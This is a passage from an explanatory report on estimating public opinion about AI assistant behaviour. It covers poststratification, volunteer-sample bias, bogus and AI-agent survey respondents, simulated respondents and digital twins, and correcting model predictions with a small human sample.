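This step is the poststratification. It counts each cell in proportion to its real size, however many volunteers came from it. The regression supplies the unknown θⱼ. A simple version is:

log(θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ)) = constant + age effect + sex effect + education effect + country effect

The left-hand side rewrites a share so that adding up the effects can never give a result below 0% or above 100%. The model uses everyone with a degree to estimate the effect of having one, so it can make a prediction even for a cell with no volunteers.

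The regression is "multilevel" because it treats the country effects, for example, as draws from a single bell curve and estimates from the data how wide that curve is. This pulls countries with few volunteers towards the average. If country is the only trait in the model, the estimate for a country is roughly:

w × (the country's own share) + (1 − w) × (the overall share), where w = n / (n + v/s²)

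Here n is the number of volunteers from the country, v is the variance of a single answer (about 0.25 for a fairly divided question) and s is the typical distance between a country's true share and the average. Suppose s is 10 percentage points, so v/s² is 25, and 40% of people say yes overall. If 9 of a country's 15 volunteers say yes, its raw share is 60%, but w is only 0.375 and the estimate is 47.5%. With 225 volunteers and the same raw share, w would be 0.9 and the estimate 58%. The method gives small samples less weight because their results are mostly noise, but it will underestimate how unusual a country is if that country really differs from the rest.

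Analysts could treat the prompts in a dataset like CoVal in the same way, so that a result from 17 people also draws on responses to similar prompts. This would make the individual figures less erratic, but it would understate the difference where people feel quite differently about one prompt than about similar ones.

MRP needs more information about the population than raking does, because the analyst must know the number of people in every combination of traits. Many national censuses provide this, but no census covers the world's AI users. A company could use its account records for country and frequency of use, but it probably wouldn't know its users' education or politics.

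Like the adjustment cells described earlier, MRP depends on the people who take part in each cell answering like those who don't. Researchers can't check this with data from volunteers, however much they collect. Even a badly unbalanced sample can give a good estimate if the condition holds, but otherwise MRP applies the volunteers' opinions to the whole population.

In the earlier example, 40% of adults use the assistant, and 55% of users and 30% of non-users say yes, so the true share saying yes is 40%. Suppose that 64% of the volunteers in every age, sex and education group are users. The share saying yes in every cell is then 0.64 × 55% + 0.36 × 30% = 46%, so the MRP estimate is also 46%, which is 6 points too high. A sample ten times the size would give the same estimate.

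Adding AI use to the traits that define the cells would solve the problem completely in this example. But the developer would need to know how many people in each cell use AI, and the census doesn't include that question. The best source is a random survey that does, so the accuracy of a weighted volunteer sample may partly depend on someone else having paid for a random one.

### Do volunteers think like everyone else about AI?

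In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to experiment with public input on AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behave in general. Most teams also struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. Weighting by age, sex and education corrects for optimism only to the extent that optimism correlates with those traits.

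GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* compares members of one German survey panel who joined in different ways. Those who joined through Meta's platforms used ChatGPT somewhat more often than those who joined through the ALLBUS, a long-running national survey with a random sample.

The most direct test comes from the Sentience Institute, which in late 2024 gave the same questionnaire on attitudes to AI to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from a group of commercial panels led by Ipsos. The researchers used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and weighted both samples to the census. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found statistically significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the questions. Prolific respondents saw less risk in AI and were less concerned about how people treat it. Among them, 57% supported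 a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

The Prolific participants were also much more familiar with AI. Before weighting, 64% of them had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Pauketat and colleagues found that adjusting for experience with AI mostly didn't help, even though this looks like the problem in the example above. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and familiarity with AI together explained only about 4% of the gap between the samples in moral concern about AI. For beliefs about whether AIs have minds, adjusting for these traits widened the gap by about 44%. People who join Prolific differ in some other way that the researchers didn't measure.

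The weights for the Prolific sample covered only age, sex and race, and a fuller set might have narrowed some of the differences. With samples this large, a difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. More importantly, the Ipsos respondents came from commercial panels too, so nobody can say which sample was closer to the truth. Still, with estimates of 57% and 66%, at least one must be wrong by 4.5 points or more, even though both samples match the country on the traits used to weight them. Chance could explain only part of that. Since the Global Dialogues recruit through Prolific, their participants may differ from the public in the same unexplained way.

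### How volunteers compare with known facts

No government keeps records of people's opinions about AI, so the clearest measurements of volunteer samples' accuracy concern other subjects. In the 2021 comparison described earlier, Pew Research Center weighted its three volunteer samples the same way as the random panels. The volunteer samples' average errors were still 6.4, 6.1 and 5.0 percentage points, about twice those of the random panels. Each volunteer sample missed between 11 and 17 of the 28 benchmarks by more than 5 points. Their average error was about 11 points among adults under 30 and also among Hispanic adults.

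This is strong evidence that standard weighting doesn't make volunteers as accurate as a random panel, since the weights were equally elaborate for both. However, all three random panels overstated voter turnout, while two of the volunteer samples came within 1 point of the true figure.

The comparison also can't show how much of the volunteers' error came from unusual people choosing to take part. In the volunteer samples, an average of 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon things, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. Many volunteers also claimed to receive three or four kinds of government benefit, a combination that almost nobody has. Pew concluded that much of the error came from "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully.

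Weighting can't correct for bogus respondents, and may make the problem worse. They often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want those groups and so admit them to more surveys. If a sample has too few young people, the analyst gives more weight to everyone who claims to be young, including bogus respondents.

The damage depends on the type of question. If a fraction b of respondents say yes to everything, and a share P of the genuine ones say yes, the survey will report:

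(1 − b)P + b

With b at 7% and P at 40%, the result is 44.2%, about 4 points too high. If the true share is only 3%, the result is 9.8%, more than triple the true figure. A developer can avoid most of this error by asking people to choose between two statements, "the assistant should give its own view" and "the assistant should not", and randomising their order. If bogus respondents then choose at random, the result is (1 − b)P + b/2, or 40.7% in the first case. Ranking several responses, as OpenAI's participants did, is less exposed to habitual yes-saying for the same reason.

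### Removing bogus respondents

Researchers have tried to filter out bogus respondents, with mixed results. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew study, compared three ways of filtering them out of a survey of 11,114 American volunteers conducted shortly after the 2024 presidential election. The first was a set of trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, to which 10% said yes. The second was a commercial prescreening system that checks people's answers and devices before they start. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national file of voters. Mercer reweighted the remaining respondents after each screening.

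| Screening | Respondents kept | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average order effect (points) | Harris's lead over Trump (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% | 7 | 0 |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| Prescreening | 5,745 | 2% | 4 | 6 |
| Voter-file match | 3,977 | 12% | 9 | 7 |

The order effect, which is how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first, is a better measure of whether screening worked than the fall in yes-saying. Trap questions catch people who say yes too readily, so some of that fall comes automatically from removing them. Trap questions and prescreening each roughly halved the order effect, but prescreening discarded nearly half the sample to do so, and nobody knows how many of those people were genuine.

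Matching to the voter file made the data worse. About half of the respondents reasonably declined to give their name and address, and the method excluded them. They were the more honest half, since only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to be identified.

A volunteer sample can be accurate by luck, and removing bogus respondents can expose a selection bias that they were hiding. Trump won the election by about 2 points. The unscreened sample had the candidates tied, which was closer than any of the screened versions. Mercer explains that the genuine volunteers leaned towards Harris, and that bogus respondents, who disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, happened to cancel this out. In an earlier Pew study, such respondents had mostly claimed to have voted for Biden, so they may just pick the winner. A developer surveying people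 about AI behaviour would have no election result to check the sample against.

### AI agents as respondents

A developer that pays for human opinions could also get answers from an AI, possibly its own. Mercer classed only 1% of the written answers in the 2024 survey as probably AI-generated, but that count included only answers in an obvious AI style, and AI agents have since become far better at completing tasks in a web browser.

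Researchers disagree about how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught agents but rarely flagged humans, then ran them on samples of about 75 to 205 respondents from each of seven platforms. The share failing at least one test was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among the people tested in person.

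Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found far fewer agents, with 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. Two of the researchers work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), which also quotes an outside researcher calling the study rigorous. The gap between the two sets of results is smaller than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues' failure rates can include both agents and humans who looked up an answer or pasted in text.

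Their study asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Anyone surveying the public about AI should expect respondents who fail such tests to make opinion look more favourable to AI than it is.

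Real people can also ask a chatbot for help, which is harder to detect. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 completed studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. Nearly two-thirds of the assisted submissions came from 5% of the workers, and more than half included help with something subjective, such as an attitude or preference. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

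Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions they had approved or rejected, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI. Workers therefore have little financial reason to stop using it. For now, though, a contamination rate of 1% on a platform like Prolific can move a survey percentage by at most 1 point, much less than the 9-point gap between two panels of mostly real people on banning sentient AI.

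Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human respondents between platforms were several times larger than agents or AI assistance could explain. Panels that recruit their own members did best, and marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources did worst. The better panels charge more per person but cost the least per respondent who met the researchers' quality standards.

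## The case for simulated respondents

With a simulated public, there is nobody to recruit, pay or screen for bots.

### Building a simulated public

*Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to survey simulated respondents. The researcher looks up the distribution of traits such as age, race and party in the target population and draws a persona (a description of a person) at random from it. The researcher then gives the model the persona, written in the first person ("I am 52 years old. I am a moderate Republican. I attend church every week."), followed by the survey question. The researcher repeats this for as many personas as they like and tallies the answers.

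Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately, so some of their personas probably had odd combinations, such as a very conservative Democrat. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, avoided this by copying whole profiles from real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researcher can either have it write an answer or read the probability of each answer directly. If the probability of "yes" is 0.7 for some persona, about 70 of 100 written answers would be "yes", so generating them would add no information.

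The last step is averaging over the Nⱼ people of each type j, as in poststratification. The model's probability that such a person says yes, qⱼ, takes the place of the true share, θⱼ:

Σ Nⱼqⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

MRP estimates θⱼ from real answers to the same question, whereas the language model supplies qⱼ from patterns in its training. The bias is:

Σ Nⱼ(qⱼ − θⱼ) / Σ Nⱼ

In the running example, two-fifths of adults use the assistant. Among users, 55% want it to give its own view, compared with 30% of non-users, so the true share among all adults is 40%. If the model predicts 60% for users and 40% for non-users, the overall estimate is 48%, 8 points too high. If it predicts 60% and 27%, the two errors nearly cancel and the estimate is 40.2%. A simulation can therefore estimate the national share accurately even when its prediction for every group is wrong.

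Argyle and colleagues use personas because the people whose writing trained the model aren't a cross-section of the public. Drawing the personas from a good survey or census corrects the mix of people, but not the model's predictions about each type of person.

### The argument for simulation

The best argument for simulation is that polls with low response rates already depend on models. When 3% of the people selected respond, pollsters use a weighting model to account for the other 97%. Anyone who accepts such a poll is trusting that model, so it's fair to ask which model best predicts the answers of the people who didn't respond. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) cites nonresponse, incomplete sampling frames and interview fatigue among its reasons for trying synthetic respondents.

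This argument is right about the logic, but it leaves out how accurate random panels have been. They have come within 2.6 points of government benchmarks on average, which is a good reason to trust their weighting. Simulation would need a similar record on questions like the developer's.

Supporters also expect good predictions because language models are trained on an enormous amount of what people have written about politics, work and religion. Argyle and colleagues argue that such a model has many biases rather than one, each resembling the outlook of some group, and that a suitable persona brings out the right one. They call the degree to which this works "algorithmic fidelity", and think researchers have to establish it separately for each subject.

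The strongest practical argument for simulated respondents may be the number of questions to ask. Bachmann and colleagues identify choices that call for public input throughout AI development, from whether to build a system at all to how to label its training data and what to reward. Even a finished chatbot raises many questions. OpenAI's CoVal dataset covers 986 prompts, with an average of 16.7 people per prompt. Raising that average to 300 would take about 18 times as many participants, or roughly 18,000 people, if each did the same amount of work. A developer that wanted to test several wordings of each rule in several countries could not afford enough people.

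Simulation is also cheap and fast. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000, while Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for one of their studies. Gligorić recommends using simulated respondents to compare wordings and find ambiguous questions before real people see them. A developer could test two versions of a rule on the same personas and repeat the comparison after every redraft.

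### From vote choice to other opinions

Argyle and colleagues produced the founding result with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They gave it each ANES participant's race, age, gender, party, ideology, churchgoing and a few other traits, then had it complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for...". The table compares GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote with the survey's figure, counting only the two main parties.

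| Election | ANES participants | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-3 also predicted the right candidate for 85% to 89% of individuals, but for only 53% to 62% of independents, who lean towards neither party. The 2020 result is impressive because the model's training text ended in 2019, although the estimate was 6 points off.

Much of this success came from telling the model people's party and ideology, which are almost enough to predict their vote. *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up study in which accuracy fell to slightly over 60% without those two traits. No trait in a census is likely to predict someone's views on opinionated chatbots as well as party predicts a vote.

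Sun and colleagues repeated the 2020 test with GPT-3.5 and their randomly assembled personas. In ten runs of 5,441 personas each, Joe Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, close to the 58.9% among ANES participants. But Biden actually won about 52% of the two-party vote. The ANES participants in this comparison leaned further towards him than voters did, and the simulation reproduced that lean because personas carry over the errors of the survey they come from. The method's performance also varied on other subjects, and was much better on income inequality than on gender roles.

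In a more recent test outside the United States, González-Bustamante and colleagues built synthetic versions of the 1,482 people in a Chilean survey, which used random selection and face-to-face interviews and had a 61% response rate. The models were more than 90% accurate on some questions about trust in institutions. They did worse on the state of the economy, and accuracy varied a lot between questions. High accuracy is easier to achieve when opinion is lopsided, because if 95% of people distrust political parties, a model that always predicts distrust will be right 95% of the time.

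### Digital twins

A persona made of census traits is the same for everyone with those traits. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, so it can differ from others of the same age, sex and party.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulated twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, took personality tests, played economic games and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how often people gave the same answers both times.

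To create a twin, the researchers put a participant's transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They withheld the answer to each question they were testing and removed survey questions that closely resembled an interview question. The study began in 2024 with GPT-4o, and the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the share of General Social Survey answers that each method predicted correctly.

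| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Persona with demographic traits only | 60.4% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, plus interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

This is the best evidence that detailed information about people helps simulate them. The twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographic personas and people's own consistency. A twin also doesn't need a full two-hour interview, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly deleted 80% of every transcript. But in the economic games, which involved real money, the twins were no better than demographic personas.

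Reports of this research often quote a figure of 85%, which is easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the figure comes from the 2024 version and means the simulated respondents were 85% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers. On that scale, the best prompted twins now score about 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so most of the 92% can be reached without knowing anything about the individual.

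A developer needs an accurate population average, and predicting individuals well doesn't guarantee one. The average answer to a question was typically 0.31 standard deviations from the real one for the demographic personas and 0.16 for the combined twins. On a yes-or-no question with a true share of 40%, those gaps would be about 15 and 8 percentage points. Simulated answers also varied less than real people's. Their standard deviation was 87% of the real one for the twins and 70% for the personas.

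Twins also inherit the selection problems of the sample they are built from. A survey firm recruited Park and colleagues' participants to match the population on six traits, but only 2.3% lacked a high school degree, compared with a target of 10.6%. A developer could instead interview a random sample and keep the twins for later questions. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests. At that rate, 1,000 people would cost $60,000 plus recruitment, which is expensive for one survey but cheap for several thousand questions. Several of the researchers have since founded or invested in companies that sell such simulations.

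### Training on past surveys and asking for the total

Another way to improve predictions is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries, broken down by groups such as women aged 30 to 44. The model starts from the national result on a question and predicts how far each group differs from it.

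Imam measured error as the share of a group's answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On 278 new questions, mostly from survey series in its training data, the model's average error was 4.5%. A simpler statistical model, which adjusted the national result by each group's usual difference from it, had an error of 5.1%. Using the national result for every group gave an error of 5.6%.

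A researcher can also skip the individual respondents and ask a model directly for a group's distribution of answers. Imam did this with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which are general-purpose models with no survey training. On 1,000 results from new questions, their errors were 3.7% and 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the specially trained model. For a yes-or-no question, these errors are the difference in percentage points from the real group's answers. This is the most favourable recent result for simulation, although other tests have found much larger errors.

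But every model in the comparison received the real national result first. A developer asking about a new rule for its chatbot doesn't have that figure, which is usually the one it most wants. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a company could survey a country once and have a model estimate how groups differ. Claude may also have seen some of the published surveys in training. Imam's company sells the trained model as part of a commercial product.

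### Simulated people in collective decisions

Some researchers want to use predicted opinions to make group decisions as well as to measure views. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), real participants write their opinions and rate a few example statements. A language model then predicts how each participant would rate statements they haven't seen, including new ones that a model writes.

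Suppose we want to represent 100 people with five statements. The procedure scores each statement by the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who like it most, and picks the statement with the highest score. It then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that if the predictions are perfect, the result is fair in a specific sense. No group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating the statements that represent them below that level.

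The researchers tested this on abortion with 100 US residents recruited through Prolific. When they hid one of a participant's ratings, the model's prediction was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. They then showed the five final statements to 100 new people and assigned 20 people to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This tested the method on real people, but the result slightly overstates how well it works, because the researchers used the new participants' own ratings to find the best assignment. A list that GPT-4o wrote in a single step scored 78 under the same rules, so the full procedure added fairly little.

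In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker version of the guarantee that allows for prediction errors and degrades gradually as they grow. It requires a limit on the error for every participant and every statement, however, and an average error of 0.93 doesn't show how large the worst errors are. They also mention an earlier pilot in which hundreds of participants produced five statements on how far chatbots should personalise their answers, which is very close to the questions developers face. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on the final statements alongside ones written by other participants, and that organisers adopt the list only if it passes the fairness test on those real votes.

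Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts consensus statements for small groups, similarly relies on predictions. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), a model predicts how much each participant will like each draft, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick the winner.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, go further and have models take over part of the discussion. Their data came from sessions in which three to five people in the UK gave opinions on a political question, criticised a model's draft consensus and received a revised one. They trained models on sessions with 1,828 participants to write the criticism a given person would have written, then tested them on 462 other people, replacing either one group member's criticism or everyone's.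 By their standard, a model is a good representative if the group reaches an outcome that suits the person as well as it would have with the person's own criticism, even if the model doesn't reproduce the person's words.

With the trained representatives, the revised statements scored about as well as the originals. But the scores were a model's estimates of people's agreement, and no participants judged the revised statements. Unusual criticisms also tend not to affect the consensus the system writes, so replacing one person's criticism may change little even if the imitation is poor. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test. They intend the representatives for testing decision procedures and reject them as "substitutes for human accountability".

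*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) has language models play fictional characters, rather than particular people, in simulated political systems. The characters have traumas, fears and ambitions. The paper concludes that constitutional rules and mediated deliberation help to align societies of AI agents. That may be useful for designing groups of agents, but the project, which the paper calls "a mirror into LLMs perception of humanity", does not measure what any population wants.

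### What the margin of error measures

The usual margin-of-error formula is for random samples. A researcher can put 10,000 simulated answers into it and get a margin of about 1 point, but the result isn't valid, because nobody in the population had any chance of answering and so there are no selection probabilities to calculate with.

One might object that the personas can come from a random sample. Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a census and gives their descriptions to the model. Write xᵢ for person i's description and f(xᵢ) for the model's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. As before, πᵢ is the person's chance of selection and Iᵢ is 1 if the draw selects them. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is now:

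Σ Iᵢf(xᵢ)/πᵢ

The estimate's average over all possible draws is Σ f(xᵢ), the number of yeses the model would produce if the researcher gave it everyone's description. The margin of error correctly describes the uncertainty about that total. But the developer wants Σ Yᵢ, the number of people who would say yes themselves, and the margin doesn't measure the difference between the two totals. The same problem arises when digital twins built from a random sample answer a question that the real people haven't answered.

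Sun and colleagues' ten runs show this in practice. Biden's share averaged 57.4%, and each run was within 1 point of that. Pooling all 54,410 answers gives a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 57.0% to 57.9%. The ANES participants' figure, 58.9%, is outside that interval. The error was small in this case, but another thousand runs would only have narrowed the interval around 57.4%.

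Zhou and colleagues used repeated sampling to study the population that a model represents. They had GPT-3.5 generate 30 random samples of 200 Americans, inventing both the people and their traits. The samples were consistent with one another, as repeated samples from a real population would be, but they were also consistently wrong about some things. In one sample, 21% of the people were Black, compared with 12% in the census, and the average over all the samples was also significantly too high. The researchers could detect this error only because they had the census for comparison. To check simulated answers to a new question about how an AI should behave, a developer would have to ask some real people.

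## The case for correcting model predictions with a small human sample

A developer can combine real and simulated respondents. It can have a model predict everyone's answer, put the same question to a small random sample of real people, called a calibration sample, and use their answers to correct the predictions. The corrected estimate has a valid margin of error, which simulation alone can't provide, and it can be more precise than an estimate from the human sample alone.

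### The difference estimator

In the earlier example, two-fifths of adults use the assistant and 40% of all adults would say yes. The model predicts 60% for users and 40% for non-users, so its national estimate is 48%. Suppose the developer asks 500 randomly drawn adults, and by chance 225 are users instead of the expected 200. Of the 500, 206 (41.2%) say yes. The model's average prediction for the same 500 people is 49%, which is 7.8 points too high. Subtracting 7.8 points from the national estimate of 48% gives a corrected estimate of 40.2%.

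The corrected estimate is closer to the truth than one from the model or the sample alone. The correction removes nearly all of the model's bias. It also accounts for the sample having too many users, because the extra users raise both the predictions and the answers.

As before, write Yᵢ for person i's answer, f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction, πᵢ for the chance of selection, and Iᵢ for whether the draw selects the person. The difference estimator is:

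estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ Iᵢ(Yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/πᵢ

The first term is the average prediction for the whole population. The second estimates the average gap between answers and predictions, with Horvitz-Thompson weights. Over all possible draws, Iᵢ averages πᵢ, so:

average of estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ

The predictions cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. If the model predicted "yes" for everyone in the example, the estimate would be 100% + (41.2% − 100%), which is the survey's 41.2%.

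The proof assumes that the predictions don't depend on the sample's answers. A developer that fine-tunes its model on those answers, or picks the prompt that fits them best, needs answers from other people to calculate the correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried several ways of splitting 1,000 human responses between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The developer also must use one version of the model throughout, since a correction measured on one version may not fit another.

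### The same formula in statistics and machine learning

Survey statisticians have known this estimator for fifty years. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Statisticians usually made the predictions with a regression on census or administrative records. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach to machine learning, with confidence intervals that are valid without any assumptions about the algorithm making the predictions. Mozer shows that the two formulas are identical for a population average.

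The newer work adds methods for estimating quantities such as regression coefficients. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive versions for randomised experiments, which would suit a developer comparing two wordings of a rule. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2025) reintroduces the Horvitz-Thompson weights for samples where some people are more likely to be selected than others.

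Survey theory treats the population as fixed, so the only randomness is in who gets sampled. Prediction-powered inference usually assumes instead that the people who answered and the people who didn't are random draws from the same population. This assumption fails if the people who answered are volunteers who differ from everyone else.

### How much precision the predictions add

For a simple random sample from a large population, the difference estimator's variance is the variance of the gaps, Y − f, divided by n. Without a model, the estimate's variance is the variance of Y divided by n. Predictions therefore help only if the gaps vary less than the answers do. If each prediction were a coin flip, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the added noise would make a sample of 500 people only about as precise as a sample of 245 without a model.

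To avoid this, the analyst can scale the predictions by a number λ:

estimate = sample's yes share + λ × (average prediction for the population − average prediction for the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The variance is:

[Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, f) + λ²Var(f)] / n

This is lowest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives:

lowest variance = (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, and effective sample size = n/(1 − ρ²)

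Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers. The best λ is the slope from regressing answers on predictions, so statisticians call this the regression estimator, though machine-learning researchers call it PPI++.

| Correlation between prediction and answer | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 |
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |

With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human sample alone. In practice the analyst has to estimate λ from the sample, and *No Free Lunch* points out that the guarantee applies to large samples and may not hold in small ones.

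The correlation in the running example is only 0.25, even though users are 25 points more likely than non-users to say yes. With the model's predictions, the sample of 500 people gives about the same precision as 533 people would without them. If the model instead gave each person one random yes or no, drawn with the same 60% and 40% probabilities, the correlation would drop to about 0.05 and the gain would almost disappear. A developer should use the model's probabilities, or average many answers per persona.

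Correlations above 0.5 between model predictions and people's answers are probably rare for opinions. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured correlations of 0.44 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on how Americans rate their own health. At 0.44, combining the predictions with a sample of 500 people would give an estimate about as precise as surveying 620 people without them. Most political and social attitudes are harder to predict from the traits in the personas than health, which depends heavily on two of them, age and income.

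People's inconsistency also limits how well a model can predict their answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gave the same answer two weeks later about 80% of the time. If that were true of an evenly split yes-or-no question, even a model that predicted each person's exact probability of saying yes would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with their actual answers.

### What the studies have found

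In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating language models' predictions as "potentially informative observations" alongside human answers, and used the method to estimate what influences people's decisions in moral dilemmas. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275. By the formula above, adjusted for the number of predictions, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

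Krsteski, Gligorić and colleagues used a much smaller sample of 100 people. They estimated Americans' average calorie intake, how people compare their standard of living with their parents', and how they rate Supreme Court justices' neutrality. Depending on the method, the uncorrected simulations missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true averages less than 95% of the time. The tuned correction reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%, some of which was probably chance error from sampling only 100 people.

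The gain in precision was much smaller, averaging 1% to 7% across the methods. Without tuning, the correction lost an average of 32% to 43% of the effective sample size. The best λ was low: about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The researchers used small or older models, so newer ones may do better.

Wei and Zhu tested newer models on 37 questions from the General Social Survey, mostly about opinions, and 46 from a national health survey. They made predictions for more than 3 million people in census data. The best language model increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for the opinion survey and 2.6% for the health survey. With the best λ, a correlation of about 0.17 would produce a gain of 2.8%. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because Wei and Zhu gave the predictions full weight and collected a single answer per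 person.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examined two more datasets. The first pairs over 2,000 people's answers to behavioural-economics questions with those of digital twins run on GPT-4o. The second pairs a large US political survey with answers generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tuned correction cut the average squared error by 3.6% and 1.5% respectively. The best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of the 133 in the second, so the model's answers did not help on those questions.

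The table applies each study's gain to a sample of 500.

| Study | Real people | Gain in effective sample size | What 500 people would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues, moral dilemmas | 10,000 decisions | at most 13% | 564 |
| Krsteski and colleagues, average by method | 100 | 1% to 7% | 507 to 535 |
| Wei and Zhu, opinions | 3,544 | 2.8% | 514 |
| Wei and Zhu, health | 78,132 | 2.6% | 513 |
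| Ye and Yoganarasimhan, behavioural economics | subsamples of about 2,000 | 3.7% | 519 |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan, politics | subsamples of a large survey | 1.5% | 508 |

A developer that adds model predictions to a sample of 500 people can expect only a small gain, equivalent to perhaps 10 to 60 more people. Pew pays its panel members $11 on average, and at that rate 14 more people would cost about $150 plus recruitment. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's bias would be just as happy to use those answers alone, and for a single survey question the answer is often yes.

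The correction is very valuable, however, to a developer that had planned to rely on simulation alone. Wei and Zhu found that some language models' uncorrected averages differed from the survey's by about one standard deviation or more. On a yes-or-no question to which 40% of people would answer yes, one standard deviation is 49 percentage points.

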